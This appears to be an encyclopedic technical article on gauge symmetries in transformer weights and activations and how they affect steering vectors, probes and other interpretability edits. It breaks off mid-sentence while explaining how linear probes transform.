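# Gauge-based intervention methods for language model internals

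## What a gauge-based intervention is

A gauge-based intervention is an edit to a language model's internal activations whose design or testing accounts for the fact that many coordinate systems describe those activations and all give the same outputs. Physicists call this freedom of description a gauge freedom. It matters in practice because people who edit a model's internals often conclude, for example, that a certain direction represents honesty or that coordinate 17 handles refusals. Some of those conclusions would change if somebody relabelled the internal coordinates without altering the model's behaviour.

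No single established method is called "gauge-based intervention". Researchers working on steering, model merging and interpretability have all started using the word "gauge" in the last few years, but not all with the same meaning. Others study the same problem without using the word.

### Activations, layers and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation uses weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text, and activations, which are vectors of numbers that the model computes anew for each text.

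At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, this vector has 1,600 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, a row from a learned table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. With r for the stream at some layer, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the step in simplified form as

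r_next = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r)

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which carry information between token positions. A head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get queries and keys, and the match between a query and a key sets how much information one position takes from another. Another learned matrix produces the values, which contain the information the head carries. MLP stands for a small network that works on each position separately. The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the stream that real layers perform first. This omission is harmless here, but normalisation strongly affects which changes of coordinates a real transformer permits.

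After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix to get the logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Users can't distinguish two models that produce the same logits on every input, even if the models' activations differ.

### Steering by addition

The commonest edit to activations is also the simplest. Pick a layer, call the residual stream there h, and while the model runs, replace

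h → h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. Nobody retrains anything, and the weights stay as they were.

Most work computes v as a difference of means. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each trait they studied, with one prompt in each pair high in the trait and the other low. For formality, one prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and its partner asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. They recorded the activations at a middle layer, averaged them separately over the formal and informal prompts, and subtracted one mean from the other. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, but v can still include differences other than the trait. For example, an email to colleagues and a text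 to a friend also differ in medium and reader.

A well-known example from *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), is even cruder because it uses a single pair of prompts instead of two sets. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, and added the scaled difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". Steering changed the continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Similarly, a vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

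Researchers add the vector in different places. Turner and colleagues add it at chosen token positions, while *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes adding it to one layer's output at every step of generation.

Steering has side effects, and we call any change besides the intended one "collateral change". When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an open model from Meta, away from toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112. The disfluency score, where lower is better, rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and the continuations became somewhat less relevant to their prompts. Both scores changed much less on the newer LLaMA-3, where toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7. Much of the interest in gauge freedom comes from the hope of getting the intended change with less collateral change.

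### Gauge freedom

Height is an everyday example, because its value depends on where the surveyor puts zero. A roof may be 62 metres above sea level and 12 metres above the street, while the floor below it is 59 metres above sea level and 9 metres above the street. The roof is 3 metres above the floor whichever zero is used, and the rest of the building is also unchanged. Using sea level as zero is a convention that makes heights comparable but adds no fact about the roof.

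Units are a second convention, and with this one an instruction to change something can go wrong. If two builders are told to "raise the roof by 3", the one who works in metres will raise it higher than the one who works in feet. The instruction has to change with the units for the roof to end up in the same place.

A two-layer linear network has the same freedom. Let the first layer turn an input x into an activation h = Ux, and let the second turn h into an output y = Wh. Now take any invertible matrix A, replace U by AU, so that the activation becomes Ah, and replace W by WA⁻¹. The new output is

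WA⁻¹ · Ah = Wh

and A has dropped out. A small example makes this concrete. Suppose h = (3, 1) and W = (2, 5), so that the output is 2·3 + 5·1 = 11. Let A double the first coordinate. The activation becomes (6, 1), the weights become (1, 5), and the output is 6 + 5 = 11 again. Someone who looked only at the activations would conclude that the first coordinate had become twice as strong. Nothing about the network's behaviour corresponds to that.

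A gauge transformation is a change of internal coordinates of this kind, with the weights adjusted so that every output stays the same. A model's gauge orbit is the set of all weight settings that such transformations can reach from it. Gauge fixing means using a stated rule to choose one weight setting from each orbit, much as map-makers choose sea level as the zero point for height.

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) gives three conditions for a gauge transformation of a transformer's weights. The rule for changing the weights must not depend on their values. It must have an inverse. It must also leave the predicted probabilities identical for every possible input, though the intermediate states may differ and usually do. By van Nierop's count, about 1.5 million of the 117 million parameters in the small version of GPT-2, or 1.3%, are redundant in this sense. The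 share is small because every layer shares one residual stream, and the normalisation and nonlinear functions inside the layers rule out most of the choices of A that the linear toy model allows.

There is some evidence of this arbitrariness in trained models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open research model, that differ only in their random starting point. The rotations that best align their residual streams are statistically indistinguishable from rotations drawn at random. The nine copies do not compute exactly the same function, so they do not lie on one gauge orbit, and the result is evidence about training more than about symmetry. It suggests that training does not settle on preferred axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports a similar finding, and also that models trained to use a basis chosen in advance adopt it with no loss of quality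 on later tasks. Such training fixes the gauge, which would let researchers compare two of these models without aligning them first.

### Four uses of the label

Work on editing or examining language models uses these ideas in four distinct ways, and the differences affect how much we can conclude from a result.

One use is to test findings by rewriting a model along its gauge orbit. The rewritten model behaves identically by construction, so any finding that changes under the rewriting depends on the choice of coordinates. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) shuffles the coordinates of the residual stream and flips some of their signs, so coordinate 17 in one copy can be minus coordinate 203 in another copy that computes the same function. He rewrote TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) this way and transformed steering vectors for sentiment,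 sycophancy and refusal by the same rule. Their effects matched the originals to within 0.00003 on average, but the lists of the ten largest coordinates before and after had almost no entries in common. A paper that named those ten coordinates as the location of sycophancy would be reporting arbitrary labels unless it also stated the coordinate system.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) turns the idea into a checklist for gradient-based diagnostic tools. The steps are to apply a function-preserving transformation at several strengths, confirm that the logits have not changed, and check whether the tool still selects the same attention heads or examples. If the selection changes, it depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights is used to represent the function.

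This use is exact because the equality follows from algebra, but rounding in the computer can produce a misleading difference. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) rescales the residual stream by a different factor at each depth, in a way that provably leaves the logits unchanged, and finds that the common 16-bit number format bf16 produces a drift of about 3% where the true difference is zero. The check therefore has to run at 32-bit precision. The paper also acknowledges that its rescaled network needs an extra multiplier on the path that carries the stream past each layer. An ordinary transformer has no such multiplier, so the two networks compute the same function but have different architectures.

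The label also covers covariant edits, whose effect on the output is the same in every equivalent coordinate system. In the toy network, steering with v = (1, 0) at strength 1 moves the activation from (3, 1) to (4, 1) and the output from 11 to 13. In the rewritten network, (1, 0) moves the output only to 12, but the converted vector Av = (2, 0) moves it to 13. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove the general rule for translating an edit between descriptions of a layer with a linear map followed by a nonlinearity. If h becomes Ah and W becomes WA⁻¹, then v has to become Av, and the steered outputs agree at any strength. As they point out, steering a frozen model cannot make this change of coordinates, because the change requires new weights.

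A more ambitious way to make edits independent of coordinates is to describe them as changes to constraints instead of as vectors. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) models a system as a set of constraints on its internal variables and treats an intervention as a change to a constraint. A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value, and a soft one penalizes some values more than others. The framework comes from the theory of causal models. Reading it as a method for covariant edits is an interpretation, though a natural one, because a constraint keeps its content when the whole system is rewritten in new variables.

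Constrained steering keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the steering vector along directions that barely affect the output. The Jacobian J is the matrix that describes how small changes in an activation change the logits. Steering with a vector v at strength α shifts the logits by roughly αJv. The null space of J contains the vectors that J maps to zero, so adding one of them to v doesn't change the predicted shift. For example, if an activation has three coordinates and the output depends only on the first two, an editor can set the third component of v to any value without affecting the output.

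This matters for editing because the null space of J varies with the prompt. A direction that does almost nothing on the prompts an editor wants to leave alone may still have an effect on the prompts the editor wants to change, so an edit confined to such directions may cause less collateral change.

This use is approximate because J captures only the first-order effect, and for smooth networks the error grows with the square of the steering strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath discuss null-space freedom and the rewriting of weights in the same paper but distinguish between them. The null space gives different vectors with nearly the same effect in one model, whereas rewriting the weights gives two descriptions of one edit. Other writers distinguish them less carefully, so a reader who sees "gauge freedom" in a paper on steering should check whether the weights change.

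Finally, some work compares local coordinate systems by transport, which means carrying a vector from one to the next. If the coordinate systems are consistent, a vector carried around a closed loop should return unchanged. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. It estimates the rotation that best matches the activations around neighbouring inputs, then multiplies the rotations around a closed loop of inputs. The net rotation is the holonomy. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) computes related statistics for three language models. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because its measured holonomy looks no different after the paraphrases used to compute it are randomly reassigned.

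Transport applies the mathematics of gauge theory to rotations that relate one model's activations on different inputs, rather than to transformations between sets of weights that compute the same function. Applying one of these rotations may change the model's output. A holonomy measures how a model arranges its representations. This matters for interventions when someone wants to use one steering vector across many contexts and needs to know whether it represents the same thing in each.

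### Two lookalikes

A search for the term also turns up two lines of work that have little to do with gauge-based intervention. *The Quantum LLM* (Laine, 2025) posits a "semantic gauge field" that acts between words carrying "semantic charge", by analogy with electromagnetism. It presents the field as a mathematical construct and does not claim that language models are quantum systems. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes GAUGE, an acronym for a framework that monitors the emotional risk of a chatbot conversation. GAUGE estimates this risk from the model's output probabilities for a list of emotion words and does not edit activations.

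## Which changes provably leave a transformer's output unchanged

In the two-layer linear network, any invertible matrix A could go between the layers because the two weight matrices multiply each other directly. Some pairs of weight matrices in a transformer also multiply directly, but many are separated by a nonlinear function, a normalisation or a rotation that depends on the token's position. For those pairs, A works only if it can pass through the intervening step and still cancel on the other side.

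In the formulas below, x is the residual stream after normalisation, d is the stream's width, and d_k is the head size (the number of entries in one head's query or key). W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that turn x into a query, a key and a value, and W_O turns the head's result into a vector that the layer adds to the stream. A superscript T means transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

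### Inside an attention head

The score that sets how much position i takes from position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key:

score = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Replacing W_K by A W_K and W_Q by (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q, where A is invertible, leaves every attention score unchanged, because the product W_Qᵀ W_K becomes W_Qᵀ A⁻¹ A W_K and the A cancels. For example, a query (1, 1) and a key (3, 1) give a score of 4. If we halve the first coordinate of every query and double the first coordinate of every key, the vectors become (0.5, 1) and (6, 1), and the score is still 4. A has d_k² entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so each head has d_k² dimensions of freedom here.

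For a head of size 64, the symmetry has 4,096 dimensions if queries and keys may be multiplied by different matrices whose effects cancel in the dot product. This count follows from the symmetry that *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists for attention. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) applies the same matrix to both, so only rotations and reflections preserve the dot product, and the count falls to 2,016.

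The value and output matrices have the same freedom. If a_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the head adds W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j to the stream at position i. Replacing W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹, for any invertible B, leaves this unchanged, because the a_ij are scalars and B therefore moves out of the sum and cancels against B⁻¹. This adds another d_k² dimensions of freedom per head when values have the same size as keys, as they usually do.

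A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so renumbering the heads leaves its output unchanged as long as each head's four matrices move together. Renumbering is not a continuous change, so it adds no dimensions, but it multiplies the number of equivalent descriptions. The 12 heads in one layer of the small GPT-2 can be ordered in about 479 million ways.

Some models also add a learned constant vector, a bias, to every key. Without rotary position embeddings, this bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. That doesn't change the shares that softmax computes from the scores, so the bias has no effect on the model's output. Morrow (2026) proves in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that attention contains such biases, though he regards them as mostly a curiosity.

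Morrow's main result is that using more heads makes a smaller share of the query and key weights redundant. A single head as wide as the stream has 2d² query and key weights, and half of them, d², are redundant. If the same number of weights is split among H heads of size d/H, each head has only (d/H)² redundant dimensions, and the redundant share falls to 1/(2H), or about 4% with 12 heads. Morrow points out that this complicates the usual explanation for why several heads work better than one. The heads may learn different relationships between words, as the architecture's inventors intended, but more of the weights also affect the output.

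### Rotary embeddings and shared keys

Many current models tell attention about word order through rotary position embeddings (RoPE). The model splits each query and key into d_k/2 pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K x_j

where R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between i and j. After the change of coordinates, the middle of this product is A⁻¹ R A, which has to equal R at every distance.

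Most choices of A fail this test. In the earlier example with query (1, 1) and key (3, 1), if R turns the key by 90 degrees to (−1, 3), the score is 2. In the rewritten head, R turns the key (6, 1) to (−1, 6), and its dot product with the query (0.5, 1) is 5.5. If A instead doubles both key coordinates, and both query coordinates are halved, the score stays at 2.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies the matrices A that leave the output unchanged under RoPE. They rotate each pair of coordinates by some angle and scale both coordinates by the same factor, and the angle and factor can differ between pairs. Rotating and uniformly scaling a plane commute with any other rotation of that plane, so A commutes with RoPE's rotation R and cancels with A⁻¹. Each of the d_k/2 pairs has two free parameters, so the freedom falls from d_k² dimensions to d_k,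 or from 16,384 to 128 for a head of size 128. Values and outputs keep their full freedom because RoPE does not affect them.

Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, because several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Changing the coordinates of the shared keys requires the matching change in every query head in the group, so the group has one A instead of one per head. The group also has only one B, because every head's W_O must undo the same change to the shared values.

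These reductions matter to people who want to use the freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for coordinates in which storing a model's numbers at low precision degrades the model less. The method uses rotations between values and outputs but leaves queries and keys alone, because the remaining rotations there have too few parameters to help much. The paper counts d_k/2 such parameters per head, half the number above, because it excludes stretching.

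### Feed-forward neurons

The MLP in each layer computes a list of intermediate numbers, called neurons. Neuron n contributes φ(u_n · x) w_n to the MLP's output, where u_n is the vector of its incoming weights, w_n is the vector of its outgoing weights, and φ is a nonlinear function. The MLP adds these contributions, so again their order doesn't affect the output.

Whether a neuron also allows rescaling depends on its activation function φ. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying u_n by c and dividing w_n by c leaves the output unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu note that the hyperbolic tangent allows only a change of sign. GELU, the smooth function used in GPT-2, allows neither rescaling nor a change of sign.

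Llama and many other recent models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, a gate g_n and a linear part u_n, and contributes

SiLU(g_n · x) · (u_n · x) · w_n

SiLU is another smooth function that does not allow rescaling, so the gate vector g_n cannot be rescaled. The linear part can, because multiplying u_n by any nonzero c and dividing w_n by c leaves their product unchanged. This gives one dimension of rescaling freedom per neuron. Permuting SwiGLU neurons requires moving g_n, u_n and w_n together.

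A larger change of coordinates can mix the neurons without changing the output. *GaugeQuant* notes that one can rotate the neurons' values after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in the outgoing matrix. The weights can absorb the inverse rotation but not the first one, so the model has to perform that one while it runs. The result is a different architecture that computes the same function, like the rescaled network in *Gathered, Not Admitted*.

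### The residual stream

Because all layers share the residual stream, changing the stream's coordinates affects nearly every matrix in the model. Normalisation determines which of these changes can leave the output unchanged. Van Nierop works out which ones do for LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, and the argument carries over to RMSNorm, which Llama uses.

RMSNorm divides the stream r by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Multiplying coordinate 5 by its gain before applying a weight matrix has the same effect as multiplying column 5 of that matrix by the gain. Folding all the gains into the matrices that follow and setting the gains to 1 therefore leaves the transformer's output unchanged.

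The remaining normalisation step divides the residual vector r by a quantity proportional to its length. A rotation Q preserves length, so normalising Qr gives Q times the normalised r. The transformer's output therefore stays the same if every embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by Q on the left, and every matrix W that acts on the normalised stream is replaced by WQᵀ. Because QᵀQ is the identity, each layer computes what it did before and adds a rotated copy of its old result to the rotated stream. The output matrix then undoes the rotation. Reflections also work, and the set of allowed Q has d(d−1)/2 dimensions, where d is the width of the stream.

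A general invertible matrix changes the output because it lengthens some vectors more than others, so the division would rescale them by different amounts. Enlarging the whole stream by one factor leaves the output almost unchanged, but not exactly, because implementations add a tiny constant before dividing to avoid division by zero, and that constant does not grow with the stream. If the gains remain a separate step and differ from one another, only shuffling the coordinates and flipping their signs leave the output unchanged, and each gain must move with its coordinate. Sweeney applied these changes to TinyLlama.

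LayerNorm is slightly more restrictive because it also subtracts the mean of the entries. Van Nierop therefore allows only rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged, which form a group of dimension (d−1)(d−2)/2.

His derivation also explains why the whole model must use the same rotation. Each layer adds its result to a copy of the stream that bypasses the layer, and the two must be in the same coordinates. Van Nierop shows that each layer could have its own rotation if the architecture had extra matrices on these bypasses. The extra freedom offsets the parameters in these matrices, so the net number of parameters does not change. He concludes that an ordinary transformer is a gauge-fixed version of a theory like those in particle physics, with the layers in the role of time, though the algebra above does not depend on this interpretation. François and Ravera, who are physicists,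 are more cautious. They explicitly do not claim that transformers have gauge symmetries in the sense of field theory, and take only the general strategy of removing redundant variables.

### The final softmax

One last freedom sits at the output. If every logit rises by c, softmax gives

e^(z_k + c) / Σ_m e^(z_m + c) = e^(z_k) / Σ_m e^(z_m)

because e^c appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. In terms of weights, one can add the same vector to every row of the output matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position equally. This adds d dimensions if the output matrix is separate from the embedding table. Unlike the other symmetries, it preserves the probabilities but changes the logits, so an experiment that reports the rise of a single logit should compare it with the others.

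### Counting the freedom in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a stream of width 4,096. Each layer has 14,336 neurons and 8 key-value heads of size 128, each shared by four query heads. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and separate input and output tables, these dimensions imply 8.03 billion parameters, consistent with the model's name. The following count is calculated from these dimensions and the formulas above, not taken from the literature.

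| Freedom | Dimensions in each place | Number of places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and outputs | 128² = 16,384 | 8 × 32 = 256 | 4,194,304 |
| Queries and keys | 128 | 8 × 32 = 256 | 32,768 |
| Residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 | 1 | 8,386,560 |
| SwiGLU scaling | 1 | 14,336 × 32 = 458,752 | 458,752 |
| All four | | | 13,072,384 |

The total is about 0.16% of the parameters, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the single rotation of the residual stream. RoPE and shared keys almost eliminate the freedom between queries and keys, which would be 16.8 million dimensions if all 32 query heads had their own keys and no rotary embedding. The table assumes the gains are already in the neighbouring matrices. Counting the 266,240 gains as redundant, along with the 4,096 dimensions of the logit shift, would raise the share to 0.17%.

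By the same arithmetic, van Nierop appears to overcount the redundant dimensions in a LLaMA model with 65.2 billion parameters. He gives 201 million, or 0.3%. His formula allows d_k² dimensions between queries and keys in every head, but LLaMA uses RoPE, which leaves only d_k. With that change, the total falls to about 118 million, or 0.18%. The SwiGLU scalings, which he leaves out, add less than 2 million. His numbers for GPT-2 are unaffected because GPT-2 has no rotary embedding.

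### Whether the list is complete

Each symmetry above has a proof, but the proofs don't exclude further symmetries. Zhao and colleagues give a small example of one that is easy to miss. The neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x both when a = b = 0 and when a = 0 and b = −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other.

For attention, mathematicians have largely closed this gap. Tran and colleagues build on an earlier theorem for attention without rotary embeddings (RoPE). Suppose two attention layers compute the same function, all their matrices have full rank, and no two heads in a layer have the same product W_Qᵀ W_K. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and renumbering the heads and changing coordinates inside them turns one layer into the other. The rank and distinctness conditions fail only for a negligible set of weights. Tran and colleagues prove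 the counterpart for attention with RoPE, where fewer changes to the queries and keys preserve the function.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same description of the heads and test it on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, which confirms that the formulas work in real models with all their components. Invalid ones produced large errors, but this is weaker evidence that no other transformations work, because only a few were tested and the proof has to rule out the rest.

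The word "complete" also needs a qualification. Wang and Wang describe a full model's symmetries as the product of its layers' symmetries, which omits the rotation of the residual stream. They report more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions for a model with 110 million parameters. With 12 layers of 12 heads of size 64, the head symmetries come to 1,179,648. Van Nierop reports 1,473,409 for GPT-2, which has the same shape, and the difference of 293,761 is exactly his rotation of the stream. The two counts agree if Wang and Wang's covers the attention heads with the stream's coordinates held fixed. For a whole Llama-type model, 0.16% is therefore best read as a lower bound.

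### The geometry of equivalent weights

*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a second paper by the same pair, studies how the equivalent settings fit together. We can treat each possible setting of the weights as a point. All the points in one gauge orbit give the same function, so we can collapse each orbit to a single point. The space of collapsed orbits is called the quotient, and the whole arrangement is called a fibre bundle, with the orbits as fibres over the quotient.

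A rule called a connection separates weight changes that affect the output from those that don't by splitting each small change into a part along the orbit and a part at right angles to it. The Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of how much a small change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities, cannot supply this rule alone because every move along an orbit has length zero. Wang and Wang therefore add the ordinary distance between weight settings to define the split.

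Because the connection has curvature, a series of small updates can change the model's function and then restore it without returning the weights to their starting point, even if none of the updates has any part along the orbit. The weights can end up elsewhere on the same orbit, at a point that depends on the route they took. This displacement is a holonomy of the weights, different from the holonomy of activations that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis measure.

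The authors turn the theory into two diagnostics. One splits a gradient into its two parts, and the other estimates holonomy around small loops. They report that their checks agree with the theory. A plain gradient should have no part along an orbit, because the loss is constant there. Morrow observes that optimisers with momentum or other terms can break this rule, and his small training runs show updates that lie partly along the redundant directions. A training run may therefore drift along the orbit for reasons unrelated to what the model learns.

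Wang and Wang (2026), in *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, relate this curvature to the bispectrum, an algebraic quantity that gauge transformations leave unchanged. They prove that, in a linearised version of the problem, curvature gives a lower bound on the bispectrum's energy. The bound held in 98.9% of their checks, on models with 4 to 24 heads, and the relationship persisted through 10,000 training steps. They want a test of whether two sets of weights are equivalent that needs less computation. Because the bound sometimes fails outside the linearised setting, it can help with screening but cannot certify equivalence.

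These theorems concern weight changes that have no effect on any input. If a change is not on the list, completeness implies only that the output differs on some input. The difference could be a billionth on one strange prompt or large enough to turn every answer into nonsense, and the theorems don't distinguish these cases. They are even less informative about steering, which changes no weights. The small share of exact redundancy also doesn't mean that the other 99.8% of the parameters matter much. Morrow contrasts his result, that about 90% of the parameters in certain attention networks have some effect, with pruning experiments suggesting that only 10% to 20% are meaningful. Most of what a model could do without is only approximately redundant, so symmetry cannot be used to find it.

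### Working only with invariant quantities

A researcher can use only quantities that are the same in all coordinates, instead of choosing one set of coordinates. François and Ravera propose doing this throughout the transformer. For queries and keys, the invariant is W_Qᵀ W_K, the product in the score formula, and for values and outputs it is W_O W_V. For activations, they use the dot products between all pairs of token vectors, which stay the same when the stream is rotated. They also describe a form of training whose updates have no component along an orbit.

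The first product removes the redundancy in W_Q and W_K. In a model of width 4,096 with head size 128, the two matrices together have 1,048,576 entries. Their product is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of rank 128, and the set of such matrices has 1,032,192 dimensions. The difference is 16,384, or 128², which is the number of free parameters in A without rotary embeddings. But storing the product as a full matrix would take 16.8 million numbers, 16 times as many as the two factors, so an invariant description removes the arbitrary choice of factors without necessarily being smaller. François and Ravera present no benchmarks and claim no gain in speed or accuracy, so for now their programme is a mathematical proposal.

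Invariants have already proved useful for a more modest purpose, which is to guess what a head does without running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how strongly RoPE can affect a head's scores. Write G(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K for the matrix that produces the scores at distance Δ. His invariant ρ is the average, over distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, of

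‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If ρ is zero, the scores do not depend on distance at any of the sampled distances, whatever the text. A large ρ means that the head could respond to distance, though it may not do so on a particular input.

Bento compares ρ with the behaviour of induction heads, which help the model predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. He measures this behaviour on repeated random sequences in four models and finds that heads with lower ρ tend to show more of it. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, is −0.74 in SmolLM2-135M, −0.71 in TinyLlama, −0.59 in Mistral-7B and −0.55 in SmolLM2-1.7B.

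That is a good result for a number computed without any text, but ρ is too imprecise to pick out individual heads. In TinyLlama, the ten strongest induction heads fall within the lowest 7% of ρ values, or about 50 of 704 heads. In Mistral-7B, finding all ten requires taking the lowest 30%, or roughly 300 of 1,024 heads. Bento says that a low ρ is not sufficient for induction.

Changes of coordinates inside a head don't affect ρ, and neither do rotations of the stream once the gains are in the neighbouring matrices. But doubling one of the gains before an attention layer and halving the matching column of every W_Q, W_K and W_V in that layer generally changes ρ, even though the model's output stays the same. Two researchers will therefore get the same value only if they agree on where to put the gains. Bento acknowledges a similar problem with softmax, where adding the same amount to all of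 one query's scores has no effect on attention but can alter ρ.

He also tries using ρ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that adjusts a model's rotary embeddings so that it can handle longer texts. Applying YaRN to every head of Mistral-7B at a fourfold extension raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37 on short texts. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. On longer texts, perplexity rose from 5.44 to 162.96 with all heads modified and to 130.34 with half modified. Both versions did much worse than the unmodified model, at lengths it already handled. The comparison lacks a version that modifies a random half of the heads, so the smaller increase in perplexity may come from modifying fewer heads rather than from choosing them by ρ.

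## Why one edit can act differently in equivalent models

Two models can give the same output for every text and still respond differently to the same edit. This happens when they compute the same function in different internal coordinates and the edit is defined in terms of those coordinates, such as "set coordinate 1 to zero". *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* makes this argument for language models as part of its case for treating interventions as changes to constraints.

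### The same clamp in two coordinate systems

Clamping a coordinate means setting it to a fixed value. Suppose an activation is h = (2, 1) and the readout weights are (1, 1), so the output is 2 + 1 = 3. Clamping the first coordinate to 0 changes the activation to (0, 1), and the output falls to 1.

We can now rewrite the model with the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] (each inner bracket is a row), a shear that adds the second coordinate to the first. The activation becomes (3, 1), the readout weights become (1, 1)A⁻¹ = (1, 0), and the output is still 3. But clamping the first coordinate to 0 now gives (0, 1) and an output of 0.

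The results differ because the first coordinate of the rewritten model is the sum of the two original coordinates. Setting that sum to zero while leaving the second coordinate alone has the same effect as moving the original activation to (−1, 1), which was not the intended edit. The original first coordinate is the new first coordinate minus the second, so repeating the original edit means setting the new first coordinate equal to the second. This gives (1, 1) and an output of 1, as before.

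If the original edit multiplies the activation by P, the edit in the rewritten model has to multiply that model's activation by APA⁻¹. Here P is [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and APA⁻¹ is [[0, 1], [0, 1]], which sends (3, 1) to (1, 1).

The paper describes two places in a transformer where one edit can act differently in equivalent models: a feed-forward layer and the values in an attention head. The attention example is exact, but the feed-forward example is weaker because it applies A after the nonlinearity, which requires an extra multiplication while the model runs.

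Removing a whole attention head has the same effect in every equivalent model, as long as the editor tracks the head's number. The exact symmetries of attention change coordinates within a head or renumber whole heads, and a head output of zero stays zero when multiplied by any matrix. These symmetries therefore don't support the paper's further claim that deleting one head in the original model corresponds to deleting a mixture of heads in the rewritten one.

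### Editing constraints instead of coordinates

The paper addresses this by editing constraints. It expresses each constraint as an energy, a function that is lowest at the state a mechanism produces. A hard intervention forbids every state that violates a chosen condition, and the system then settles into the remaining state with the lowest energy.

The paper gives no numerical example, but we can apply its definitions to the clamp above. Suppose the energy is (h₁ − 2)² + (h₂ − 1)², which is lowest at (2, 1). If we allow only states where h₁ = 0, the minimum is at (0, 1) and the output is 1. In the rewritten model, the same energy is (h′₁ − h′₂ − 2)² + (h′₂ − 1)², and the condition h₁ = 0 becomes h′₁ = h′₂. The minimum is then at (1, 1), and the output is again 1.

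The condition alone does not determine the edit, because many activations satisfy h′₁ = h′₂. The one nearest to (3, 1) by ordinary distance is (2, 2), which gives an output of 2. Holding the first coordinate fixed and moving the second gives (3, 3) and an output of 3. The energy determines what else moves when the condition is imposed, so the editor needs to know the right energy.

The paper makes strong assumptions to prove that its edits behave like interventions in an ordinary causal model. Each energy term must involve only one variable, its direct causes and its own background factor. The total energy must have a single minimum, and editing one term must leave the others unchanged. The paper also works in an "adapted chart", meaning coordinates in which the variables already separate according to the causal structure.

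Nobody knows such coordinates for a language model. The paper acknowledges that until someone identifies a model's mechanisms, an edit to its activations is only a diagnostic, not a principled causal operation. It suggests extra measurements and training penalties to narrow down the coordinates, but leaves experiments to future work. In effect, the proposal replaces the problem of choosing coordinates with that of finding the mechanisms, which is currently harder.

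### How directions, probes and projections transform

A more modest repair is to keep edits as vectors and matrices and work out how each must change when h becomes Ah. This requires no causal model, and the rules below are ordinary linear algebra.

A stored edit is different from a recipe for computing one. Sweeney had to convert his stored steering vectors before using them in a rewritten TinyLlama. A recipe, such as "subtract one mean from the other", can be rerun on the rewritten model's activations. The recipe is covariant if it produces the converted edit without anyone needing to know A.

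Differences of means pass this test for every invertible A. The mean of the rewritten activations is A times the original mean, so the difference v becomes Av, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's rule requires.

Linear probes follow a different rule. A probe is a classifier that computes a score w · h from an activation, for example to predict whether a statement is true. The score should be the same number in both models, so the new weights w′ must satisfy w′ · Ah = w · h for every h, and the solution is

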